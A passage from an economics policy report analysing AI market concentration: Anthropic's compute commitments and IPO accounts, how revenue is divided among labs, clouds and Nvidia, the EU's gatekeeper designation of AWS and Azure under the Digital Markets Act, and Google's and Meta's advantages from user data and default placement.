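Other cloud companies now have contracts of similar size. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally from a market news site, lists about $300 billion for the American software company Oracle, all of it from OpenAI, and $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion. If it accounts for exactly that much of Amazon's total, OpenAI accounts for about $138 billion. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, is therefore also a large supplier to Anthropic's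 main rival, and Microsoft sells compute to both laboratories.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are unknown. Anthropic had to disclose many of its terms in autumn 2026, when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The table follows two summaries of Anthropic's filings, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

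| Supplier | Anthropic's minimum spending | How Anthropic can leave | Supplier's investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract | Bought about $10 billion of shares in 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract | Bought about $5 billion of shares in 2026 and may provide up to $15 billion more |
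| Microsoft | $44.9 billion by May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver | Owns shares |

A minimum payment can tie a customer to a supplier without an exclusive contract. Anthropic can use any cloud, but if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. Until it reaches the minimum, extra compute from that supplier costs it nothing, so a rival would have to offer compute for free to win the work. This has little effect while Anthropic needs all the compute it can find. It would matter much more if demand for Claude fell, or if a newcomer, perhaps a European one, offered cheaper compute.

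The suppliers' further investments also depend on growth. Google can hold back funds if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's money arrives in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips Anthropic leases from it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom normally adds 9 per cent annual interest to the debt instead of collecting it. At that rate the debt would double in just under eight years.

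These investments give the suppliers little formal control. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of its non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Amazon's ownership is capped at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, although each can waive its own cap.

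The suppliers' influence comes mainly from compute. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first when compute is scarce. Anthropic has reduced this risk by building software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. That took years of investment, which a smaller laboratory probably could not afford.

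Anthropic needs the three large cloud companies more than they need Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier with that supplier's total revenue. The commitment equals 4.1 per cent of revenue at Google's parent company Alphabet, 2.1 per cent at Microsoft and 1.5 per cent at Amazon, but about 23 times current revenue at Nscale, a British data-centre company. Losing Anthropic would hardly hurt the three American companies but could ruin Nscale.

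### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to September 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

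The accounts also contain some evidence of price competition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, or about 3.5 per cent of what Anthropic would otherwise have earned. This is a modest cut for one quarter, though the figure excludes the benefit to customers of getting a better model for the same price.

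Anthropic's future commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months, slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

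Anthropic is not close to running out of money, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has kept $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic's growth is mostly circular spending. In the first half of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue, so investors had to pay for much of it. A year later these costs were 55 per cent of revenue, so sales more than covered them.

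### Where 100 dollars of revenue goes

Compute took 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports. That figure makes it possible to trace $100 of sales through the AI value chain, but only with these assumptions:

- The customer buys directly from Anthropic, so no reseller takes a cut.
- Anthropic pays the whole $58 to outside companies that host its compute.
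- The hosts spend half of this on accelerators and networking, counting each chip's price evenly over its working life. This share is a guess, because hosts do not publish it.
- Nvidia supplies all of that equipment at its latest margins, which leave 67 cents of each dollar as operating profit after about 25 cents for production and 8 cents for research and other operating costs.

| Recipient and purpose | Amount |
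|---|---|
| Anthropic: staff, sales, donation charges and other costs | $45.30 |
| Anthropic: operating loss | –$3.30 |
| Hosts: electricity, buildings, staff, interest and profit | $29.00 |
| Nvidia's suppliers: chip manufacturing, memory and packaging | $7.30 |
| Nvidia: research and other operating costs | $2.30 |
| Nvidia: operating profit | $19.40 |
| Total | $100.00 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia earns $19.40 in profit from a sale on which Anthropic loses $3.30. The result depends heavily on the guess about what share of their receipts the hosts spend on Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia's profit would be about $15.50 if they spent 40 per cent and about $23.30 if they spent 60 per cent.

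Anthropic does much of its work on Trainium chips and TPUs, so the assumption that all the chips come from Nvidia is wrong in its case. When Google hosts Claude on its own TPUs, it keeps part of the profit that Nvidia would have made and shares the rest with partners such as Broadcom. Anthropic gains only if Google charges less for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips.

The shortage of compute also makes the hosts' income look unusually high. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. The company has not said how much more it paid than under long-term contracts. If the price was 50% higher, the premium came to about $1.7 billion, or nearly 10% of revenue. Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper capacity, some of it in data centres that partners will build for its use alone. Much of the premium could therefore disappear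 within a few years.

Little of the $100 reaches Europe. If the data centre is in Europe, local firms and workers receive part of the hosts' $29, mostly for electricity and construction. ASML earns a small part of the $7.30 when chipmakers buy its equipment.

The example also leaves out the gains from owning shares in the laboratories. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it by 2036. Amazon had invested $8 billion by early 2025 and added about $5 billion in April 2026. The gain is on paper, and Anthropic values the convertible notes that make up most of the holding $15.7 billion lower than Amazon does. Still, the holding could be worth so much only if investors expect the laboratory to make large profits of its own, rather than lose them all to cloud and chip companies.

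### Two explanations of concentration

The large technology companies have built up many ties of this kind. Frost and colleagues found that the listed American giants now work in three to four layers each, and counted their investment deals. In the latest period, ending in 2024, the giants accounted for nearly 70 per cent of deals in the model layer, 33 per cent in applications, 32 per cent in cloud infrastructure and 15 per cent in compute. The study compares the giants only with other AI producers, so its figures leave out deals made by venture capital funds alone. It also counts deals regardless of size, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the model layer the giants own or control.

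Economists disagree about why a few firms might end up with most of the profit. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for foundation models itself tends towards concentration. Akimitsu considers theirs the most rigorous economic work on the subject. They start from economies of scale. The cost of serving each customer stays the same, but the cost of training a model is spread over all of them. A model that costs $5 billion to train adds $500 to the cost of each customer if the developer has 10 million of them, but only $50 if it has 100 million. Economies of scope also favour large developers, and the best engineers and data are scarce.

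Strong price competition today is consistent with this argument. Once several laboratories have paid for training, each gains from any sale at a price above the marginal cost c, so competition can push prices down until none of them recovers the fixed cost F. Some then leave the market or merge, and the survivors can raise prices. Korinek and Vipra also worry that a leading firm might gain a permanent lead, and that owners of compute might use it to favour their own models.

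*Old moats for new models* (2024), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, examines whether AI inventors can stop others from copying their work and who owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to sell an invention. For AI, these include compute, data and access to customers. If rivals can copy a model quickly but few firms own data centres or popular software, most of the profit goes to the owners of those assets, even if they did not develop the model. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect tight control of complementary assets to produce a concentrated market in which newcomers play subordinate roles. They think the best hope for open models may be a large technology company that releases them to weaken its rivals.

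The two explanations lead to different policies. If training costs drive concentration, Europe could help by funding models or stopping the leading laboratories from merging. If complementary assets matter more, a publicly funded European model would still need chips, cloud computing and customers that other companies control.

### Testing the explanations against 2026

The number of competing laboratories counts against a strong version of Korinek and Vipra's argument. The largest laboratory had only 19 per cent of the model use Akimitsu measured among software developers, and Chinese and American companies regularly release frontier models. The gap between leaders and followers is also small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the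 best publicly available closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by task, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

A three-month lead limits what a closed laboratory can charge, because customers who can wait will soon be able to run a similar model for little more than the cost of compute. But most of Anthropic's large customers have not waited. By September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. They evidently consider the best current model and the service around it worth paying for.

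The cost of staying at the frontier is better evidence for Korinek and Vipra's view. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and predicted $5 billion to $10 billion for models trained in 2025 and 2026. AIStockWire attributes $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic, together about 89 per cent of the total. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of almost 4,000, far above the level at which American authorities consider a market highly concentrated. The tally exaggerates the concentration because it leaves out data centres that Google, Meta and others build for themselves, and it counts some contracts at their maximum value. Even so, very few independent laboratories can buy compute on this scale. Staying a few months behind the leaders is much cheaper,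 which probably explains why the market has many competitors but few leaders.

A small lead could grow if a better model helps a laboratory build the next one faster. Anthropic told investors that its models might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerating AI progress. The short gap in December 2026 is evidence that leads have not yet grown this way, although the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

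Azoulay and his co-authors better explain how the laboratories and their suppliers divide the money. Rivals can evidently catch up quickly, by copying or through their own research. Anyone who runs an open-weight model still needs accelerators and usually rents them from a cloud company, so open models put more pressure on the laboratories' income than on their suppliers'. Amazon can profit from giving Ergo away if customers then run it on Amazon's cloud. To get compute they did not own, OpenAI and Anthropic gave its owners valuable shares and promised them hundreds of billions of dollars.

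But neither laboratory plays the subordinate role that the theory predicts for newcomers. Anthropic's founders will keep most of the votes, and the company can spread its work over several suppliers. Its compute costs fell in a year from about twice its revenue to just over half of it, which would have been unlikely if suppliers could take every gain. The evidence from 2026 fits a weaker version of the theory, in which owners of scarce assets take a large share of the profit while successful laboratories gradually bargain for more.

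### Cheaper AI with lasting rents upstream

Competition among laboratories could lower prices for European users while cloud and chip companies keep the rents. Economists cannot yet tell from existing data whether this is happening, but they could test it by comparing prices and margins in each layer over several years.

To find out whether AI laboratories keep the savings from cheaper compute, economists would need to compare the cost of compute with the price of completing a fixed task to a fixed standard. A laboratory's price per word can fall while the cost of finishing a task rises, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If compute costs equal 58 per cent of a laboratory's revenue and compute becomes 30 per cent cheaper, passing on the whole saving would cut the laboratory's prices by about 17 per cent. Prices that repeatedly fell by at least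 that much would suggest strong competition among laboratories. If prices hardly moved, the laboratories would be keeping the saving.

High supplier margins during a shortage do not prove lasting rent, because buyers are competing for limited supply and high prices encourage companies to build more. Profits after the shortage ends would be stronger evidence. If Nvidia and the large cloud companies kept their margins while most laboratories, after paying for training, earned no more than an ordinary return, the profit would be staying upstream. If supplier margins fell and several laboratories became very profitable, that would count against the theory that suppliers earn lasting rent. Anthropic's swing from profit to loss in one quarter is weak evidence either way.

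Companies that build applications might not benefit from cheaper compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that sells a foundation model to two competing firms. Each firm pays to adapt the model with its own data and then sells a product to consumers. As compute becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the two firms may earn less because they compete more intensely. This is a concern for Europe, where many companies build products on American models. However, the paper assumes a single provider, and competition between model developers could leave the firms better off than the paper predicts.

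The main obstacle to these tests is missing data on costs. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and the cloud companies do not publish what they earn from hosting each laboratory. The FTC obtained confidential contracts because it could order companies to hand them over. The European Commission could collect similar information through a sector inquiry, which lets it investigate a whole market without first accusing any company of breaking the law.

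## Amazon and Microsoft under the Digital Markets Act

The cloud companies that host the AI laboratories also run much of the computing of Europe's businesses and governments. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to come under it. One of the main reasons, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, was that businesses depend heavily on the two services and find it difficult to leave. The designation should make leaving easier but will probably do much less to reduce Europe's reliance on American suppliers.

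### How cloud customers become locked in

A customer that only rents servers can change cloud provider fairly easily, because servers are much the same everywhere. However, most large customers also rent databases, security tools and other software that only one provider sells. A company can copy its data out of DynamoDB, Amazon's own database, but its applications use Amazon's commands, so engineers must rewrite and test them before they work with another database. Using open-source software such as PostgreSQL, a database that every large cloud company offers, avoids much of this work, though the provider's own product is often quicker to set up.

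Egress fees are usually a smaller obstacle to switching providers. At list prices of roughly 5 to 9 US cents a gigabyte, moving 1,000 terabytes out costs $50,000 to $90,000, about what a company might pay one engineer for a year. In early 2024, AWS, Microsoft and Google also stopped charging these fees to customers who leave entirely. The fees matter more to a company that moves data between two clouds every day.

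Committed-spend discounts reward a customer for promising to spend a certain amount. If a company buys computing with a list price of €100 million a year, a 10 per cent discount reduces its bill to €90 million. If it then moves a fifth of the work to a rival and loses the discount, it pays €80 million for what remains. The move saves money only if the rival charges less than €10 million for the work it takes over, which is less than half the first provider's list price of €20 million.

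Microsoft has an additional advantage because it sells software that companies used long before they moved to the cloud. A company that owns licences for Windows Server, Microsoft's operating system for servers, can reuse them on Azure but generally has to pay again on AWS or Google Cloud.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025, after an investigation of cloud computing, that egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's licensing harmed competition, but that committed-spend discounts did not. It also found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider each year. That rate alone does not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay, but it is very low for a market with such high spending.

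AI services now add to the lock-in. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. AI is also increasing demand for other cloud services, and AWS and Azure appear to capture much of that demand. The model is often the easiest part to move, since customers can buy Anthropic's Claude through all three large American clouds. It is harder to move the company documents that the model searches, the rules on who may see them and the software that lets the model act on the company's systems, especially if engineers built all of it with one provider's tools.

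### Cloud shares in Europe

The Commission has put European providers' share of the European cloud market at 29 per cent in 2017 and 15 per cent in 2022, which matches Synergy Research Group's estimates. A study for the European Parliament gives about 13 per cent. Synergy published the same figure for mid-2022 before revising its estimate for the year to 15 per cent, so the study probably relies on the older figure. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) also gives 15 per cent for 2024, which suggests that the decline has stopped.

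European providers lost market share, but Synergy estimates that their cloud revenue roughly tripled between 2017 and 2024. If their share nearly halved over the same period, the whole market must have grown almost sixfold.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*, reports that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while Kirkwood attributes 65 per cent to the major American providers. The estimates may differ because the sources count different services as cloud computing. By either estimate, the American companies sell more than four times as much in Europe as all European providers combined.

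### The gatekeeper test

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. A company becomes a gatekeeper for one of these services if it meets three conditions:

- It has a significant impact on the EU's internal market.
- Its service is an important gateway through which business users reach end users.
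- Its position is entrenched and durable, or will foreseeably become so in the near future.

The Commission presumes that a company meets all three conditions if it passes numerical thresholds. For the first condition, the company must have yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and must offer the service in at least three member states. For the second, the service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For the third, it must have had that many users in each of the last three years.

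Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the Digital Markets Act's company-size threshold, but their cloud services did not reach its user thresholds. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Act's annex also limits the count to end users who use a cloud service in return for payment. Netflix runs on AWS, for example, but its viewers pay Netflix and have no contract with Amazon. Similarly, a hospital that keeps its records on Azure might serve a million patients but count as one customer.

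The Act also allows the Commission to designate a company that misses the thresholds, after a market investigation. The Commission can consider evidence such as the company's size, its network effects, switching costs and its presence in several layers of a market. This is a better test for cloud computing, where a few thousand large contracts may matter more than millions of individual accounts. It also leaves more room for disagreement, because the Act does not specify how much lock-in is enough.

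### From investigation to designation

The Commission opened three investigations on 18 November 2025 (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two examined whether to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, and the third examined whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's team for all three.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, both services qualified. It cited their turnover, high switching costs, and investments that seemed to have significantly outpaced those of competitors. The companies could then inspect the Commission's file and reply.

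The final decision of 8 December largely confirmed this view. The Commission found that AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and that many businesses need them to run services for consumers in areas such as travel, healthcare and finance. It also found that both had held a leading position for nearly two decades. This overstates Azure's record, since Microsoft only began selling it in 2010, but sixteen years is still long enough to count as durable.

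### Which duties fit cloud computing

The EU wrote most of the Act's duties with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. The table lists the duties that matter most for cloud computing and some that sound relevant but hardly apply.

| Article | Requirement | Fit with cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| 6(2) | Not to use business users' private data to compete with them | Good, since cloud companies sell software that competes with their customers' products |
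| 6(6) | Not to restrict end users from switching between software and services reached through the platform | Partial: it may stop a provider from obstructing rival software, but it does not regulate prices |
| 6(9) and 6(10) | To give end users and business users free, continuous access to their data | Partial: the data can move, but the applications still need rewriting |
| 6(13) | Not to set disproportionate conditions for ending a contract | Good for standard contracts, less certain for negotiated ones |
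| 5(8) | Not to make customers sign up for another designated platform service | Poor, since databases and AI models are rarely designated |
| 6(5) | Not to rank its own products above those of rivals | Poor, since the Act's definition of ranking does not mention cloud services |
| 6(7) | To let rival products work with the platform's features | Poor, since it covers only operating systems and virtual assistants |

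Article 6(2) could matter a great deal for AI companies because a cloud provider can see how much compute a start-up uses and how fast its product is growing, which would be useful to know before launching a similar product. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that Amazon and Microsoft must keep such data separate, and that they cannot use financial penalties or long data-retention periods to hold on to customers who want to leave.

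Articles 6(6) and 6(9) protect end users, but the Act's distinction between end users and business users is hard to apply to cloud customers. Under its definitions, a bank that runs its mobile app on Azure is a business user, because it uses the cloud to serve its own customers. The same bank is arguably an end user when it runs its payroll on Azure. It would then have different rights over different parts of one contract, leaving Amazon and Microsoft ample room to dispute which rights apply.

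The duties in the table are weakest on bundling. None would clearly forbid Amazon from listing its own AI models first in its cloud menu, or from making them work more smoothly with its databases than a rival's models. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* reports that ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, wants the EU to amend the Act to include AI-related services.

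### What the Data Act adds

The Data Act, a separate EU regulation, covers cloud providers of every size and has applied since September 2025. Customers can leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible.

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for moving data out. Until then, they may charge only what the switch costs them. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay for data transfers, but only at cost.

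The help a provider must give departing customers depends on what it sells. A company that rents out raw servers must take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results from their new provider. For databases and other ready-made software, the provider's main duties are to open its technical interfaces and let customers export data in a common format. Customers therefore get the least help with the services that are hardest to leave. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) likewise describes moving an application as the part that remains hard.

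The Data Act excludes early termination penalties from its definition of switching charges, so a customer with three years left on a spending commitment could move its data for free and still owe a large sum. Article 6(13) of the Digital Markets Act may fill this gap for AWS and Azure, depending on whether the Commission regards a penalty for breaking a discount agreement as disproportionate. A blanket ban on these penalties would be a mistake, because a provider that cannot hold customers to their commitments has little reason to offer the discount.

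### Deadlines, fines and the third investigation

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. If they do not, the Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover and, according to EUbusiness, up to 20 per cent for repeated breaches. Actual fines have been much smaller. Google's €890 million fine under the Act in 2026 was well below 1 per cent of its yearly revenue.

Enforcement will also be slow. The Commission aims to decide within twelve months of opening a non-compliance case, so it is unlikely to impose a first fine over cloud services before mid-2028.

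The third investigation may matter more than the fines because of what it covers: obstacles to interoperability (whether different clouds can work together), restricted access to data, bundling and unbalanced contracts. The European Commission's *Roundtables* (2026) announced expert meetings on these subjects for 1 July 2026 and a final report by May 2027, about a month before the two companies must comply.

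That report could lead to new duties without a new law. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission extend some existing duties from one kind of platform to another through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said on the day of the designation that her officials were considering this for interoperability. According to Stanciuc, the aim would be to make it easier for customers to use several clouds at once. Banning a practice that the Act does not yet address, such as discriminatory software licensing, would probably need new legislation.

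### The objections

Amazon says the designation is wrong on the facts and the law and intends to appeal to the EU courts. An appeal does not suspend the duties unless a judge orders it. In 2024 the EU's General Court refused to suspend them for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and ByteDance later lost its case.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) makes the best legal objection, which is that businesses do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. A travel company needs servers to run its website, but customers find the site through a search engine or an app store, and AWS cannot send them to a competitor. The Commission replies that the travel company could not serve its customers at all without a cloud. The EU listed cloud computing in the Act in 2022, so its lawmakers must have thought that some cloud service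 could be a gateway. Whether AWS and Microsoft Azure are gateways is a fair question for the court.

The Chamber would rather have the Commission use Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission would then have to prove dominance and a specific abuse. Proving dominance would be difficult if neither company has close to half of the market. Such cases can also take many years. The Commission took about seven to reach its 2017 decision against Google over shopping searches.

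Amazon also warns that the decision will discourage investment in data centres and raise costs for European customers. Easier switching does make building a data centre riskier, because customers might leave. But those customers will still need computing from another provider, and demand for AI compute currently exceeds supply, so the effect on total investment is probably small.

Microsoft has criticised regulators for overlooking the growing power of Google Cloud, Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Synergy's world figures give this some support. Microsoft led Google by 21 per cent to 14 at the end of 2025, but by only 19 to 16 in the third-quarter figures for 2026 that Haranas reported. The Commission must check at least once a year whether other companies qualify as gatekeepers, and it can act if a company does not yet hold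 such a position but foreseeably will. If Google keeps growing at this rate, leaving it out will be hard to justify.

Ribera replies to the critics that customers should be free to change provider when their needs change, instead of staying with one they chose years earlier. The Commission also denies singling out American companies. All European providers together have 15 per cent of the market, so it is difficult to see which European company the Commission could have designated.

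### Switching to another American cloud

Easier switching improves competition even if every customer moves from one American company to another. A European manufacturer that can credibly threaten to leave AWS for Google will get a better price, and the money it saves stays in Europe.

The Digital Markets Act does much less for European suppliers. Suppose AWS has 30 per cent of the European market and loses a third of that, or 10 points, to other providers in proportion to their present shares. European companies have 15 of the remaining 70 points, so they would gain about two points, reaching 17 per cent. Most of the rest would go to Microsoft and Google. European providers would gain more if departing customers wanted a European cloud, but that is more a matter for the rules on public buyers than for the Act.

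The ability to switch providers has some value for security of supply even if nobody uses it. A hospital that has tested a move to a European provider could cope much better with an American order to cut it off than one that has never tried. That ability protects individual customers more than Europe as a whole. If only a tenth of the three American companies' business moved to European providers at once, those providers would need to grow by almost half, and in an emergency they could not buy the servers fast enough.

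Interoperability would probably help European providers more than the right to switch clouds does. No European company offers as many services as AWS, so few customers can replace it entirely with a European cloud. If clouds had to work together, a customer could keep most of its systems on AWS and buy storage or a database from a French or German company. Google would also benefit from this rule, and it has far more money than European providers to spend on winning those customers.

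## Google and Meta: data and access to users

Google and Meta deal directly with the public, whereas Amazon and Microsoft reach Europeans mainly through the businesses that rent their servers. Google runs the dominant search engine, YouTube and the Android phone system, and Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These services produce data that rivals cannot buy, and they let Google and Meta offer their own AI assistants to people who already use their products. The European Commission is trying to stop the two companies from using these advantages to shut out rivals, through two antitrust cases and two proceedings under the Digital Markets Act.

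### Open, licensed and exclusive data

Compute is scarce because an accelerator can work for only one laboratory at a time, so its owners can charge for it. But any number of developers can copy the same text at almost no cost, so data gives its owner market power only if the owner can keep it from others. How easily the owner can do that depends on where the data comes from.

Anyone can collect text from the public web with a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, but publishers have begun to restrict crawling. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that new restrictions had closed off about 5 per cent of the text in one widely used collection, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important sources.

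Some data owners sell access instead. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI's licence with the newspaper group News Corp is reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Leading laboratories, which spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute, can easily afford such licences, but European start-ups usually cannot.

Other data comes only from running a large service. Google can see which search results people click and whether they soon return to try another. It also trains models on some of YouTube's about 20 billion videos. Meta can use public posts on Facebook and Instagram and the questions people ask its assistant, Meta AI, but it cannot read private WhatsApp messages, which are encrypted.

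The Digital Markets Act limits this advantage somewhat by barring gatekeepers from combining a person's data from different services without consent. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), a review of the Act, confirms that the Commission has been discussing with gatekeepers how this rule applies to training AI models.

### Default placement

A company that controls a phone's operating system can install its assistant on every new phone and let people open it with a button or a spoken command, so reaching each extra user costs it very little. A rival has to persuade people to download an app or pay a phone maker to install it. Google itself paid Apple and other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on their phones and browsers.

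In its 2018 decision against Google over Android, the Commission cited evidence on the effect of defaults. In 2016, Google handled more than 95 per cent of searches on Android phones, where its apps came installed, but less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, where Microsoft's Bing was the default. Buyers of the two kinds of phone may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the default. The EU's top court upheld the decision and a €4.1 billion fine in July 2026, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*.

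Google now has the same opportunity with Gemini, its AI assistant. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Google has been replacing its older assistant on Android phones with Gemini, which probably explains part of the growth. But Gemini's models also improved a great deal over the year, and Alphabet does not publish how many people came to the app because it was the default.

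Building an AI assistant into office software does more to get it noticed than to sell it. Microsoft includes Copilot in Word and Excel, but as of January 2026 it had sold the full version for only about 15 million of its 450 million business subscriptions. In 2025, Google instead added Gemini to its business office package and raised the package's price. Customers now pay for Gemini whether or not they use it, so they have less reason to buy a rival assistant.

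### Does user data give a lasting advantage?

The BIS economists were cautious about the loop in which users supply data that improves models, and better models attract more users. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that a company can strengthen this loop by distributing a model through its own operating system. The loop's strength depends on how much a model improves with extra data.

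For ordinary text the answer is less and less. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula for a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Doubling D cuts the last term by about 18 per cent. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, doubling the data lowers the total loss from about 1.95 to 1.92, or less than 2 per cent. Small reductions in loss can still make a model noticeably more capable, but doubling the training text does not make it twice as good.

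Search data also has diminishing returns, but more data still helps with rare queries. Suppose 30 per cent of people who type a certain query click on a certain result. After n searches, the typical error in a search engine's estimate of that share is √(0.3 × 0.7/n). With 10 searches the error is about 14 percentage points, and with 100 it is under 5. With 100,000 it is about 0.1 points, so a million searches would add almost nothing. The economist Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the data it received. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the remaining difference came from less popular queries.

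Assistants need good search results too, because they look up recent facts on the web before answering. Google's search data therefore gives it an advantage on questions about current information, but not on, say, mathematics.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, weakens the advantage of owning user data in some fields. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so a developer can generate millions of problems and train on the correct solutions. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model largely in this way in 2025. The method works less well for questions whose answers a computer cannot check, such as which restaurant a person would like, and it cannot supply today's news.

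Laboratories with no platform have succeeded, which is the best evidence against a decisive data advantage. OpenAI had no search engine, phone or social network when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but in September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users, more than Gemini's monthly total. Anthropic and DeepSeek also built leading models without a large consumer service. Meta had an enormous amount of personal data and said in May 2025 that a billion people used Meta AI each month, but the Llama 4 models it had released in April disappointed developers.

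These examples are slightly less reassuring than they look. OpenAI launched ChatGPT when Google had no comparable product on the market, while a newcomer in 2026 has to compete with assistants preinstalled on phones. ChatGPT is also now a large platform that collects its own user data. On balance, access to users looks like a more lasting advantage than data, except in search.

### The four proceedings

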